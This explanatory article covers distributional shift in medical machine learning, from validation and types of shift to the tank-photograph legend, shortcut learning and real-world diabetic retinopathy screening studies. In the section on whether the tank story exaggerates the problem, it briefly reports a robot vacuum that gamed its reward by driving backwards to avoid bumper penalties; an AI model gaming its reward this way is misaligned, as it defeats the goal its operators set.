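# Distributional shift in medical machine learning: why models that do well on curated cases fail on routine patients

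## What does it mean for patients to differ from a model's training data?

Distributional shift is a difference between the data used to build a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in practice. In medicine, developers usually collect past cases, build a model on most of them and test it on the rest. Hospitals then apply the model to patients who may be older or less ill, or whose scans come from a different make of machine. The model's accuracy falls if it depended on something particular to the collected cases. A popular story from outside medicine describes a neural network that was meant to find tanks but instead told sunny days from cloudy ones.

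Clinical papers often use the term "dataset shift". *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, reserves it for cases where a mismatch between development data and live data makes a model underperform. Other writers apply it to every such mismatch, harmful or not. The wider sense is more practical because it may be unclear beforehand which differences will matter, and models tolerate some of them well, as *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) points out.

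### How a model learns from cases

A model is trained on labelled cases, each of which pairs an input, X, with a known outcome, Y. X might be a mammogram, or a set of blood results and vital signs. Y might be a biopsy result, or a record that the patient died in hospital. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The trained model estimates the probability of the outcome given the input, written P(Y|X) in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020).

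A flexible model can match its training cases very closely by fitting chance details of those cases, so a good score on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new patients. Developers therefore set aside some cases as a held-out test set, which they don't use until training ends. They then use the model's score on this set to predict how well it will do in the clinic.

A model's test score is an average over the patients in the test set. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients under 60 and for 75% of older ones. If four-fifths of the test cases are under 60, the model scores 91%. In a clinic where four-fifths of the patients are over 60, the same model scores 79%, even though its answer for any given patient has not changed. The test score reliably predicts accuracy on future patients only if they come from the same distribution as the test cases, with the same mix of inputs and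 the same relationship between input and outcome.

Statisticians call the underlying assumption "independent and identically distributed", meaning that every case, past or future, is a separate draw from one source. Kilim, Olar and colleagues (2022), in *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift*, argue that medical images violate this assumption because human tissue, physicians' labelling and the physical settings of the machines all vary. A larger test set from the same source does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the model's performance on that source, not on patients who differ from it.

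### Measuring accuracy

A single percentage leaves out a lot, so clinical studies report several measures. The table below gives invented results for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease. The model assigns each patient one of three risks.

| Predicted risk | Patients | With the disease | Without the disease | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| 7% | 200 | 14 | 186 | 7% |
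| 1% | 600 | 6 | 594 | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Suppose a hospital flags everyone in the top row for further tests. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients who are flagged, which is 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients who are not flagged, which is 780 of 900, or about 87%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which is 80 of 200, or 40%. It depends on how common the disease is as well as on the model. All three figures change with the cut-off, or threshold. If the hospital flags the middle row too, sensitivity rises to 94%, specificity drops to 66% and positive predictive value drops to about 24%.

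The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or "c-statistic" in many clinical papers) is the probability that the model ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. It does not depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient ranks higher in 78,600 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 0.87.

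Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The first and last columns match, so this model is perfectly calibrated. If it had predicted 60% in the top row instead of 40%, the ranking of patients and the AUROC would be the same, but every patient in that row would get an exaggerated risk estimate. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy whenever the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. A model that overestimates risk will lead to many unnecessary biopsies. They add that calibration usually worsens more than ranking when a model moves to another place or time.

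### Internal and external validation

In clinical research, "validation" means testing how well a model performs. Internal validation uses cases from the same source as the training data. External validation uses cases from a hospital, population or period not included in the training data.

Researchers most often test a model internally by randomly splitting one dataset into training and test parts, which they often describe as independent. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) call this a misnomer in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, because both parts come from the same source even if no patient appears in both. The parts share hospitals, scanners, years and labelling habits, so a random split can reveal that a model has memorised its training cases, but not how it performs when any of those conditions changes.

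External validation can show whether a model works on patients who differ from its training data, but one successful study is not enough. Van Calster and colleagues call a single external study a snapshot. They cite a model of hospital deaths from Covid-19 that other researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but in a new group of patients it could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and the number of deaths could be anywhere from about a quarter of the number predicted to almost twice that number. Collins and colleagues add that the external cases must represent the patients for whom the model is meant, since data used only because they are available can mislead.

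### The types of shift

Let P(X,Y) stand for the joint distribution, that is, how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. It factorises in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The joint distribution P(X,Y) of patient features X and outcome Y can be written as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). The first multiplies how common each kind of patient is by the chance of the outcome for that kind. The second multiplies how common the outcome is by how often patients with that outcome have those features. Distributional shift is any change in P(X,Y), and the standard types differ in which factor changes.

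Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on younger patients and used on older ones. The relationship the model learned still holds, but its average accuracy can fall because the new population may include more hard cases, or kinds of patient who were rare or absent in training. The new patients may also resemble one another more closely, which makes them harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models of cardiovascular risk whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the more uniform patients in the outside data, which were from clinical trials.

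Under prevalence shift, also known as label shift or prior shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. The disease becomes more or less common, but it looks the same. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other centres. An identical scan should therefore indicate a lower risk at the other centres, so a model calibrated at a cancer centre would overestimate the risk for their patients. A pure prevalence shift does not change AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks diseased patients above healthy ones, regardless of how many there are of each. But the models' AUROCs in this study were between 0.90 and 0.95 at the cancer centres and between 0.85 and 0.93 elsewhere, which suggests that the tumours or the patients differed as well.

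Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now implies a different probability of the outcome. One example is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the model predicted 7.6%. The predictions rose because patients were getting older and had more recent heart attacks, while the actual risk for a patient of a given age and history was apparently falling as care improved. AUROC showed no steady decline over the decade, so anyone tracking only AUROC would have missed that the predicted death rate had grown to almost three times the true one.

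Acquisition shift occurs when the same patient yields different data because the scanner, protocol or record system differs. Castro and colleagues add a variable Z for the patient's true anatomy and treat the image X as an imperfect measurement of Z. Acquisition shift is then a change in P(X|Z). *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a likely example from a test of Google's mammography system on British screening data. The system would have recalled 6.3% of women whose images came from an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic model. The two machines imaged different women, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

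A controlled comparison of scanners supports this, at least for the threshold. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, tested a breast cancer model on images from three manufacturers whose scanners had not been used in its development. AUROC held up, but the scores as a whole shifted, so the old threshold was no longer in the right place and the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially.

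### Mixed shifts and ambiguous causes

Each of these definitions describes one kind of shift in isolation, but Butler and colleagues judge that shifts in several components at once are "more common than not in healthcare". Castro and colleagues give an example of how two shifts can combine. Researchers train a prostate cancer model on sharp images from a powerful research scanner, mostly of younger men, and a clinic then uses it on older men with an ordinary scanner. Both the images and the patients have changed, and because image quality and age were correlated in the data, the model may have learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

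Several of these shifts can occur together, and they are hard to separate afterwards. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that performance fell between institutions and finds all five shift types in Castro and colleagues' classification relevant. For example, 36 of 78 cases were malignant in the test set from Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third collection. *The silent trial* describes a model for kidney obstruction in young children whose performance dropped steeply when its developers ran it on live patients without showing clinicians the output. The new patients were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different even after the same preprocessing. Adding age and side to the model improved AUROC only slightly.

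Identifying the type of shift correctly matters because the remedies differ. Butler and colleagues open with a fictional model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that loses accuracy at a second hospital. The investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution and use importance weighting, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new patients. This is a reasonable remedy for covariate shift, but it fails here because the second hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient. The investigators should have calibrated the measurements instead.

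In that story the relation between recorded vital signs and sepsis, P(Y|X), has changed. The same statistical symptom can have quite different origins, and two more of the paper's hypothetical examples make this concrete:

- A model predicts severe dementia partly from prescriptions of the drug donepezil. At the training clinic, doctors prescribe it only for advanced symptoms, so a prescription signals that severe dementia is near. At a clinic that prescribes early, it signals much less. Developers can leave the prescription out, or reweight the data if they have records from the new clinic.
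- A model predicts readmission for heart failure from the records of a hospital that admits only very sick patients. Patients there who have no asthma needed worse heart failure to get in, so asthma looks protective. The link comes from the admission policy and weakens wherever admission is easier. Correcting it by weighting requires data on people whom the hospital turned away.

No amount of staring at P(Y|X) separates these cases. Somebody has to know how the hospital produced the data.

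### Where the changes come from

In a letter, Finlayson and colleagues sort the causes of shift into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour. They offer the list as a checklist for clinicians and the committees that oversee hospital AI, and do not claim that it is complete.

Technology includes laboratory tests and record systems as well as scanners. Troponin is a blood marker of heart damage. Older troponin tests were positive almost exclusively in heart attacks, but newer, more sensitive ones can be positive in a variety of conditions, so a model trained on the old results will misinterpret the new ones. Changes in coding systems can have a similar effect. Finlayson and colleagues, in the supplement to their letter, cite an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million American adults around the switch from the ninth to the tenth edition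 of the International Classification of Diseases. In one of every six diagnostic categories, recorded prevalence rose or fell by more than 20% at the switch, which was too abrupt to reflect a change in patients' health.

Changes in population and setting include the move from a teaching hospital to ordinary practice. A model that predicts the course of rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. Finlayson and colleagues also include new treatments in this group. As more people took statins, which lower cholesterol, an existing model of cardiovascular risk became poorly calibrated.

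Changes in behaviour are the least obvious source of shift, because the equipment and the illness can stay the same. When the American Medicare programme introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell. Patients change their behaviour too. After the actress Angelina Jolie made her diagnosis public, more women referred themselves for genetic testing for breast cancer risk, and clinics can expect such patients to have fewer symptoms or none.

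A single event can fall into more than one group and involve more than one type of shift. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems because it was producing spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee responsible, attribute the failure to the pandemic, which changed both who the patients were and how fever related to bacterial sepsis. The false alerts made this failure visible. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent failures" in *dashi* for the more dangerous case, in which a model keeps issuing predictions without any warning that the conditions behind them have changed.

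## Did a neural network really learn the weather instead of finding tanks?

The tank story is probably untrue. People often use it to illustrate distributional shift, but nobody who has looked for the original experiment has found it. Models do fail in the way the story describes, though, and a test set held out from the same data cannot detect the problem.

In the usual version, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers collect 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on 50 of each until it classifies all of them correctly, then test it on the other 100, which it also classifies correctly. The Pentagon runs its own test on new photographs, and the network does no better than chance. Somebody then notices that the researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the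 network has only learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, told the story this way in 2008 and added that he had never tracked down a source. Fraser (1998) had already published nearly the same story, set in the 1980s, and conceded that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter".

### The search for a source

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, collects more than 20 versions of the story, which disagree about almost everything. In the oldest printed version, from Dreyfus and Dreyfus's *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), the tanks appear on the sunny day and the empty woods on the cloudy one, the reverse of Fraser's account. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, left out the weather when he told the story in a 2011 video. In his version, someone had developed two rolls of film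 differently, making one set of pictures darker, and the researchers discovered the mistake within hours. In Blay Whitby's 2012 introduction to AI, a photographer takes pictures of the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, so the network relies on the angle of the shadows. Other versions have the network separate American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts. One person remembered hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984.

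True stories also change in the retelling, so the contradictions don't prove this one false. The missing source is a bigger problem. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman (2015) noticed that the Dreyfus article calls the story a "legend", while a book that Hubert Dreyfus published in the same year repeats it almost word for word without that warning. Neither cites a source. Kaufman also found it odd that nobody who worked on such a project had come forward to say what really happened. Even so, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the story as Incident 293.

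There was a real project to find tanks. Kanal and Randall built a two-level classifier at the electronics company Philco to detect targets in aerial photographs, and described it in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964). Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports, and he mentioned no failure. The system would also have had difficulty exploiting overall brightness. A 1962 report by Kanal and four colleagues describes a processing step, the Laplacian, that replaces the brightness of each point with its difference from the points around it. Darkening a whole picture by a fixed amount leaves those differences unchanged.

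Branwen thinks the story grew out of an audience member's question at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky about a meeting he had attended in Los Angeles about half a century earlier. A speaker there showed how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin remarked that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone checked. Branwen supposes that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work, that listeners repeated the suggestion until people took it as fact, and that the researchers could not correct it because of military secrecy.

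This is plausible, but it depends on a fifty-year-old memory, and the details do not quite match. Fredkin remembered a "random net" that could be trained, whereas Kanal wrote that his group had set its weights by statistical methods instead of iterative training. Kanal's group may not have been the only one with such a project. A declassified technical report, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, lists "Tanks-Versus-Background" experiments and an adaptive learning program. Some forgotten system may have failed much as the story describes, but nobody has produced a document showing this.

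### Why the held-out photographs could not reveal the flaw

In the usual version of the story, all 100 photographs with tanks are dark and all 100 without tanks are bright. Two rules therefore give the right answer for every training photograph: "answer yes if there is a tank" and "answer yes if the picture is dark". The second rule is much easier to compute.

The researchers then test the network on the other 100 photographs. These were taken on the same days, so the two rules again agree on every picture and both score 100%. The rules disagree only on pictures of tanks in sunshine or empty forest under cloud, which the Pentagon's photographs include but the researchers' do not. If half of the Pentagon's tank pictures and half of its pictures of empty forest are dark, the brightness rule is right half the time.

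Tanks look the same in both sets of photographs, so a network that had learned to recognise them would have faced only a covariate shift. But for a network that relied on brightness, the link between brightness and label changed, because every dark picture in the researchers' collection showed a tank, while in the Pentagon's collection brightness was unrelated to whether a tank was present.

### Shortcuts and overfitting

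Brightness in this story is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training collection but is not a sign of what the model is supposed to find. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcut rules as those that work on the training data and on held-out data from the same distribution, but fail on data that differ systematically.

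In one small example, researchers trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by position instead of shape. It could also have counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set with the same arrangement cannot show which of these rules a network is using.

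Overfitting, the fitting of chance details in the training cases, is a different fault, and a held-out set does expose it. Applied to the tank photographs, the possibilities are:

| What the network relies on | Training photographs | Held-out photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised details of each picture (overfitting) | Correct | Chance | Chance |
| Brightness (a shortcut) | Correct | Correct | Chance |
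| The appearance of tanks | Correct | Correct | Correct |

People who tell the story sometimes confuse the two faults. Branwen points out that in some versions the network already fails on the held-out photographs, which would be ordinary overfitting that the researchers' own test would have caught.

### Early evidence from real photographs

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) provides better evidence than the legend. Torralba and Efros took six collections of photographs that researchers were using to develop object recognition. They trained a separate classifier on each collection to recognize pictures of cars, then tested every classifier on all six. The classifiers were support vector machines, an older method than today's neural networks.

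The scores are average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. Each test had 50 pictures with cars and 1,000 without, so a random ranking would score about 5%. On average the classifiers scored 53.4% on their own collection and 27.5% on the others. The one trained on Caltech-101, a collection of objects from web searches, scored 96.9% on its own collection and an average of 26.7% on the others. One exception was a classifier for people trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images. It scored higher on the other collections than on its own, largely because the people in two of them were much easier to find.

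Not all of the loss came from shortcuts. Caltech-101 favoured side views of cars and ImageNet had many racing cars, and Torralba and Efros accept that no reasonable algorithm could learn the side view of a family saloon only from pictures of racing cars seen from behind. But they also found that each collection had a recognisable signature. A classifier trained to identify which of 12 collections a picture came from was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. When they cropped the pictures to show only the car, a classifier choosing among five collections was still right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance.

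Larger collections and neural networks have not eliminated these signatures. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the exercise with three huge sets of web images. Their network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. They concluded that the network had learned something about the images' content.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this. The three collections contain images of different sizes, and resizing an image to a standard size leaves faint traces that depend on its original size. The researchers gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 pixels square, and the networks attributed between 746 and 831 of them to the collection where small images are most common. When they disrupted the traces by resizing every photograph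 twice, the accuracy of three networks fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. That is still about twice the chance level, so the networks must have used other differences between the collections or traces that survived the second resizing.

### Does the story exaggerate the problem?

Branwen started looking for a source because Yudkowsky had used the story in his writing on AI risk. He decided that it was a legend, and he advises people to stop telling it. He objects that it gives no idea how common or serious dataset bias is, and that it makes neural networks look like toys whose mistakes are easy to spot. He worries more about systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, because better data cannot fix them. In one of his examples, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers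 at the back.

Branwen accepts that dataset bias is real but doubts that it is common or severe. He notes that none of Torralba and Efros's classifiers dropped to near zero on another collection. But random ranking scores about 5% on the car test, so the Caltech-101 classifier, which scored 7.5% on one collection, did little better than chance. Branwen also argues that researchers use neural networks in very different settings with considerable success, and that if bias often made systems useless, people would have plenty of real examples and wouldn't need a legend. This evidence comes mostly from everyday photographs, and there are documented cases of medical models losing accuracy in new hospitals.

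He also gives technical reasons why a modern network would be unlikely to rely on brightness. These reasons are good for brightness, but several fail when the shortcut is a local detail, such as the ruler that dermatologists place beside a suspicious mole.

Normalisation rescales an image's pixel values, which can remove differences in overall brightness. This works only if developers rescale each image separately, because subtracting the same number from every image leaves the bright ones brighter than the dim ones. Normalisation also does not remove a ruler, which still stands out from the skin around it.

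Augmentation means training on altered copies of each image, such as shifted, flipped, cropped or brightened ones. A network that sees every tank in both bright and dim copies is less likely to rely on brightness. But flipping an image doesn't remove a ruler from it, and random cropping removes the ruler only sometimes. Liu and He found that stronger augmentation could make their network better at identifying which dataset new pictures came from.

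Branwen also points out that convolutional networks pass small filters over an image, so they tend to respond to edges and shapes more than to averages such as overall brightness. This makes them less likely to use brightness as a shortcut, but it also makes it easier for them to detect a ruler in the image.

Branwen's argument from pretraining is harder to assess. Developers usually start with an image network that has already learned to sort a million or more varied pictures into many categories, then fine-tune it on their own smaller collection. Branwen argues that no simple shortcut works across so many categories, so the network learns sound ways of classifying images that it will not easily lose. But a network that has learned to detect edges and objects in general can also detect rulers. The networks in Saleknia and Sabokrou's experiments were pretrained, and their training included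 normalisation and augmentation, yet they still used the resizing traces. Their task, however, was to identify which collection an image came from, so the result shows that such traces can survive the usual precautions, not that a network looking for tanks or tumours would rely on them.

Pretraining can also introduce its own biases. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that these tend to persist after fine-tuning, even when the new data do not contain them. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that pretraining slightly reduced networks' reliance on where things appear in a picture, but also passed some of that reliance on. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, however, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct an inherited bias, often with almost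 no loss of accuracy. That is less reassuring for the tank case, where the flaw is in the fine-tuning data, because a small flawed collection could presumably also overwrite something useful the network learned in pretraining.

Branwen's remaining reasons concern detection, and they hold up better when the misleading cue is confined to part of the image. Developers can draw a heatmap of the areas that most influence the output, or have the network outline the object it claims to have found. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich described how a heatmap exposed such a problem in his own work. His team was training a network to recognise 54 classes of insect, and student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The network was surprisingly accurate, but a heatmap showed that it was relying on the bubbles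 and ignoring the insects. A heatmap would probably have been less help with resizing traces, which cover the whole picture, including the insect.

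## Why do curated cases make a model look better than it is?

Even a model that has learned the real signs of a disease can do much worse in a clinic than it did in testing. Researchers usually curate (select and clean) their cases, and they tend to drop the hard ones. The resulting score may be accurate for patients like those who remain, but it is too high for ordinary patients, who include the kinds of people the researchers left out.

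There are good reasons to drop cases, but each kind of omission distorts the score differently. A model learns little from a blurred photograph, a patient whose doctors never agreed on a diagnosis has no reliable label, and a random sample of the population might include only a few people with the disease. Exam questions, which developers often use to test language models, are also curated cases.

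| What researchers leave out | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Mild and early disease | Sensitivity is too high, because the remaining cases are easy to spot |
| Conditions that resemble the disease | Specificity is too high, because the healthy group contains little that a model could mistake for the disease |
| Poor images | Both are too high, and the score ignores patients who would get no answer |
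| Uncertain diagnoses | Both are too high, because cases that divide experts are often borderline |
| Most healthy people | Positive predictive value is too high, because there are few people to flag by mistake |

### The spectrum effect

A test's accuracy changes with the mix of severe, mild and look-alike cases it is tried on. This is called the spectrum effect, and Ransohoff and Feinstein first described it in 1978. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) summarises their observation that a study can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease.

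Suppose a model flags 95% of patients with advanced disease and 60% of those with early disease. If 80% of the diseased patients in the test set have advanced disease, the model's sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. In a screening clinic where only 30% of the diseased patients have advanced disease, its sensitivity is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%. Out of every 1,000 people with the disease, the model misses 295 in the clinic, compared with 120 in the test set. Sensitivity would be the same in both settings if they differed only in how common the disease was.

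Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the effect with a simulation. Many diseases are one end of a continuous scale. Diabetes, for example, is diagnosed at a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or above. Every measurement contains some error, but the error changes the diagnosis only if it moves the result across the threshold, so a test mostly misclassifies people whose true value is close to the threshold. The simulation compared two populations in which a fifth of people had the disease. In one, people's values clustered around a single average and many were near the threshold. The test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the other, most healthy and diseased people had values that were far apart, and the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%.

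The second population resembles that of a case-control study, in which researchers recruit people with a known disease from one place and healthy controls from another. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the invented example of a test for bacterial infection in people with sore throats and similar symptoms. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. But the controls were at the clinic for bone and joint problems, so few of them would have had the viral infections that the test is meant to distinguish from bacterial ones. A second study, in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%.

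A family doctor now uses the test on patients with symptoms, a tenth of whom have a bacterial infection. A patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of having a bacterial infection according to the first study, but a 50% chance according to the second. If the second study is right, half of the patients who receive antibiotics because of a positive result would not need them.

Real tests vary in this way too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Among patients with lower blood pressure, a positive result was 17 times as likely in those with the disease as in those without it, compared with only 3.8 times among patients with higher blood pressure. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant link between a disease's prevalence and its test's sensitivity or specificity.

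When a test moves from a hospital to general screening, its sensitivity typically falls but its specificity rises, because most people in the general population are far from the threshold. However, specificity is likely to fall if the original study used unusually healthy controls.

### A measured example from eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels that can lead to blindness. Screening programmes regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and several companies sell systems that analyse the photographs. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of these systems on 201,438 consecutive screening visits in north-east London. None of the companies had used the images to develop its system.

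The English programme refers patients to hospital if they have moderate or worse retinopathy, or milder retinopathy with damage at the macula, the part of the retina responsible for central vision. The study gives results for each grade of disease, so we can calculate how a system would have scored on a more select group of patients. The table does this for MONA, one of the eight systems.

| Patients in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
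|---|---|---|
| Only moderate or worse retinopathy, compared with no visible disease | 97.9% | 95.7% |
| All patients with gradable images | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| All patients, with ungradable images counted as needing referral | 75.2% | 86.5% |

Three-quarters of the patients who needed referral had mild retinopathy with damage at the macula, and MONA flagged only 79.9% of this group. A test set of advanced cases would have left out the group in which it missed the most patients. Specificity fell because MONA flagged 44.1% of people with mild retinopathy who did not need referral, compared with 4.3% of people with no visible retinopathy. This drop is partly a matter of definition, since the systems look for any retinopathy and the people with mild retinopathy had some.

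Other systems showed a different pattern. NEC's system had a sensitivity of 99.7% for moderate or worse retinopathy and only one percentage point lower, 98.7%, for all referable disease. But it also flagged 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy. The cases the systems missed were rarely urgent. Among 18,887 referable patients with good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 who needed an urgent referral. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that such systems could safely sort patients before human graders look at the images.

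### Photographs that a system cannot read

MONA's sensitivity fell again, from 84.2% to 75.2%, when the test included photographs that human graders could not read. Many studies remove such photographs before testing. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested Google's retinopathy system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them gradable.

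Google then tried the system in working clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. Previously, nurses emailed an ophthalmologist the photographs that looked normal, in batches covering several weeks, and typically waited another week or two for the results. The new system could give an answer while the patient was still there.

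*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, giving no result for them. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a certain quality to protect its accuracy. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses believed that the rejected images showed no disease and that the appointments were unnecessary. Others lost time retaking or editing photographs. The system also had to upload each image for processing, and one nurse said that a slow connection had limited her clinic to 10 patients in the first two hours of the day.

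Refusing to answer is safer than guessing, but a score calculated only on accepted images does not count the disease that goes undetected in rejected patients. Suppose a system rejects a fifth of patients and detects 95% of the disease in the rest. If the rejected patients are ill as often as everyone else, the system finds only 76% of all the disease at the first visit. Finding the rest depends partly on whether patients make a second trip.

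The prospective study *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* analysed 7,651 patients screened in Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy, so it could work well outside the laboratory. Regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but this total combines people with disease, poor eyesight or unreadable photographs, so it does not show how much extra work image quality caused. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* accepts that the data support the system's robustness, but considers the lessons about delivering care more valuable. It also says that the study leaves important questions open.

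Picture quality and severity of disease can both differ between kinds of clinic. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, described a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, while the specialist clinics used a trained photographer. In primary care, 13% of patients had more-than-mild retinopathy, compared with 24% in the specialist clinics. Testing a system only in the specialist clinics would therefore have meant clearer pictures and a higher rate of disease than in primary care.

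*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven commercial retinopathy screening systems on 311,604 images, without removing any poor ones. The images came from 23,724 American veterans screened in Seattle or Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. Measured against the hospitals' original grades, the systems' sensitivities ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%, and their specificities from 60.4% to 83.7%. In a smaller set that experts had regraded, one system missed about a quarter of the patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. All seven systems either had regulatory approval or were in clinical use somewhere.

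Mild cases, as well as poor images, contributed to the low scores. The veterans' hospitals refer patients with any retinopathy, and 72% of the cases in the study were mild. A single tiny bulge in a blood vessel can be enough for a diagnosis of mild retinopathy. Judged against the experts, the hospitals' own graders had a sensitivity of only 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%, but they missed no case of moderate or worse retinopathy in a gradable image. Experts can easily disagree about mild cases, so a collection that keeps only the cases they agree on would lose many of them. For moderate or worse retinopathy, three of the seven systems were about as sensitive as the human graders.

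Image quality also differed between the two hospitals. Atlanta dilated every patient's pupils, trained its technicians extensively and retook poor photographs, and only 2.5% of visits there produced ungradable images. Seattle did not routinely dilate pupils, and 16.2% of visits there produced ungradable images. Positive predictive values ranged from 24.8% to 39.1% in Atlanta and from 42.0% to 62.9% in Seattle. The systems were supposed to refer patients with unreadable photographs, so much of Seattle's higher predictive value probably came from correctly flagging bad pictures rather than from finding more disease. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that retinopathy was less common in Atlanta, at 14.8% against 30.0%, but their table of patients shows that these percentages include ungradable images. Without those images, retinopathy was about equally common, at 12.3% of visits in Atlanta and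 13.7% in Seattle.

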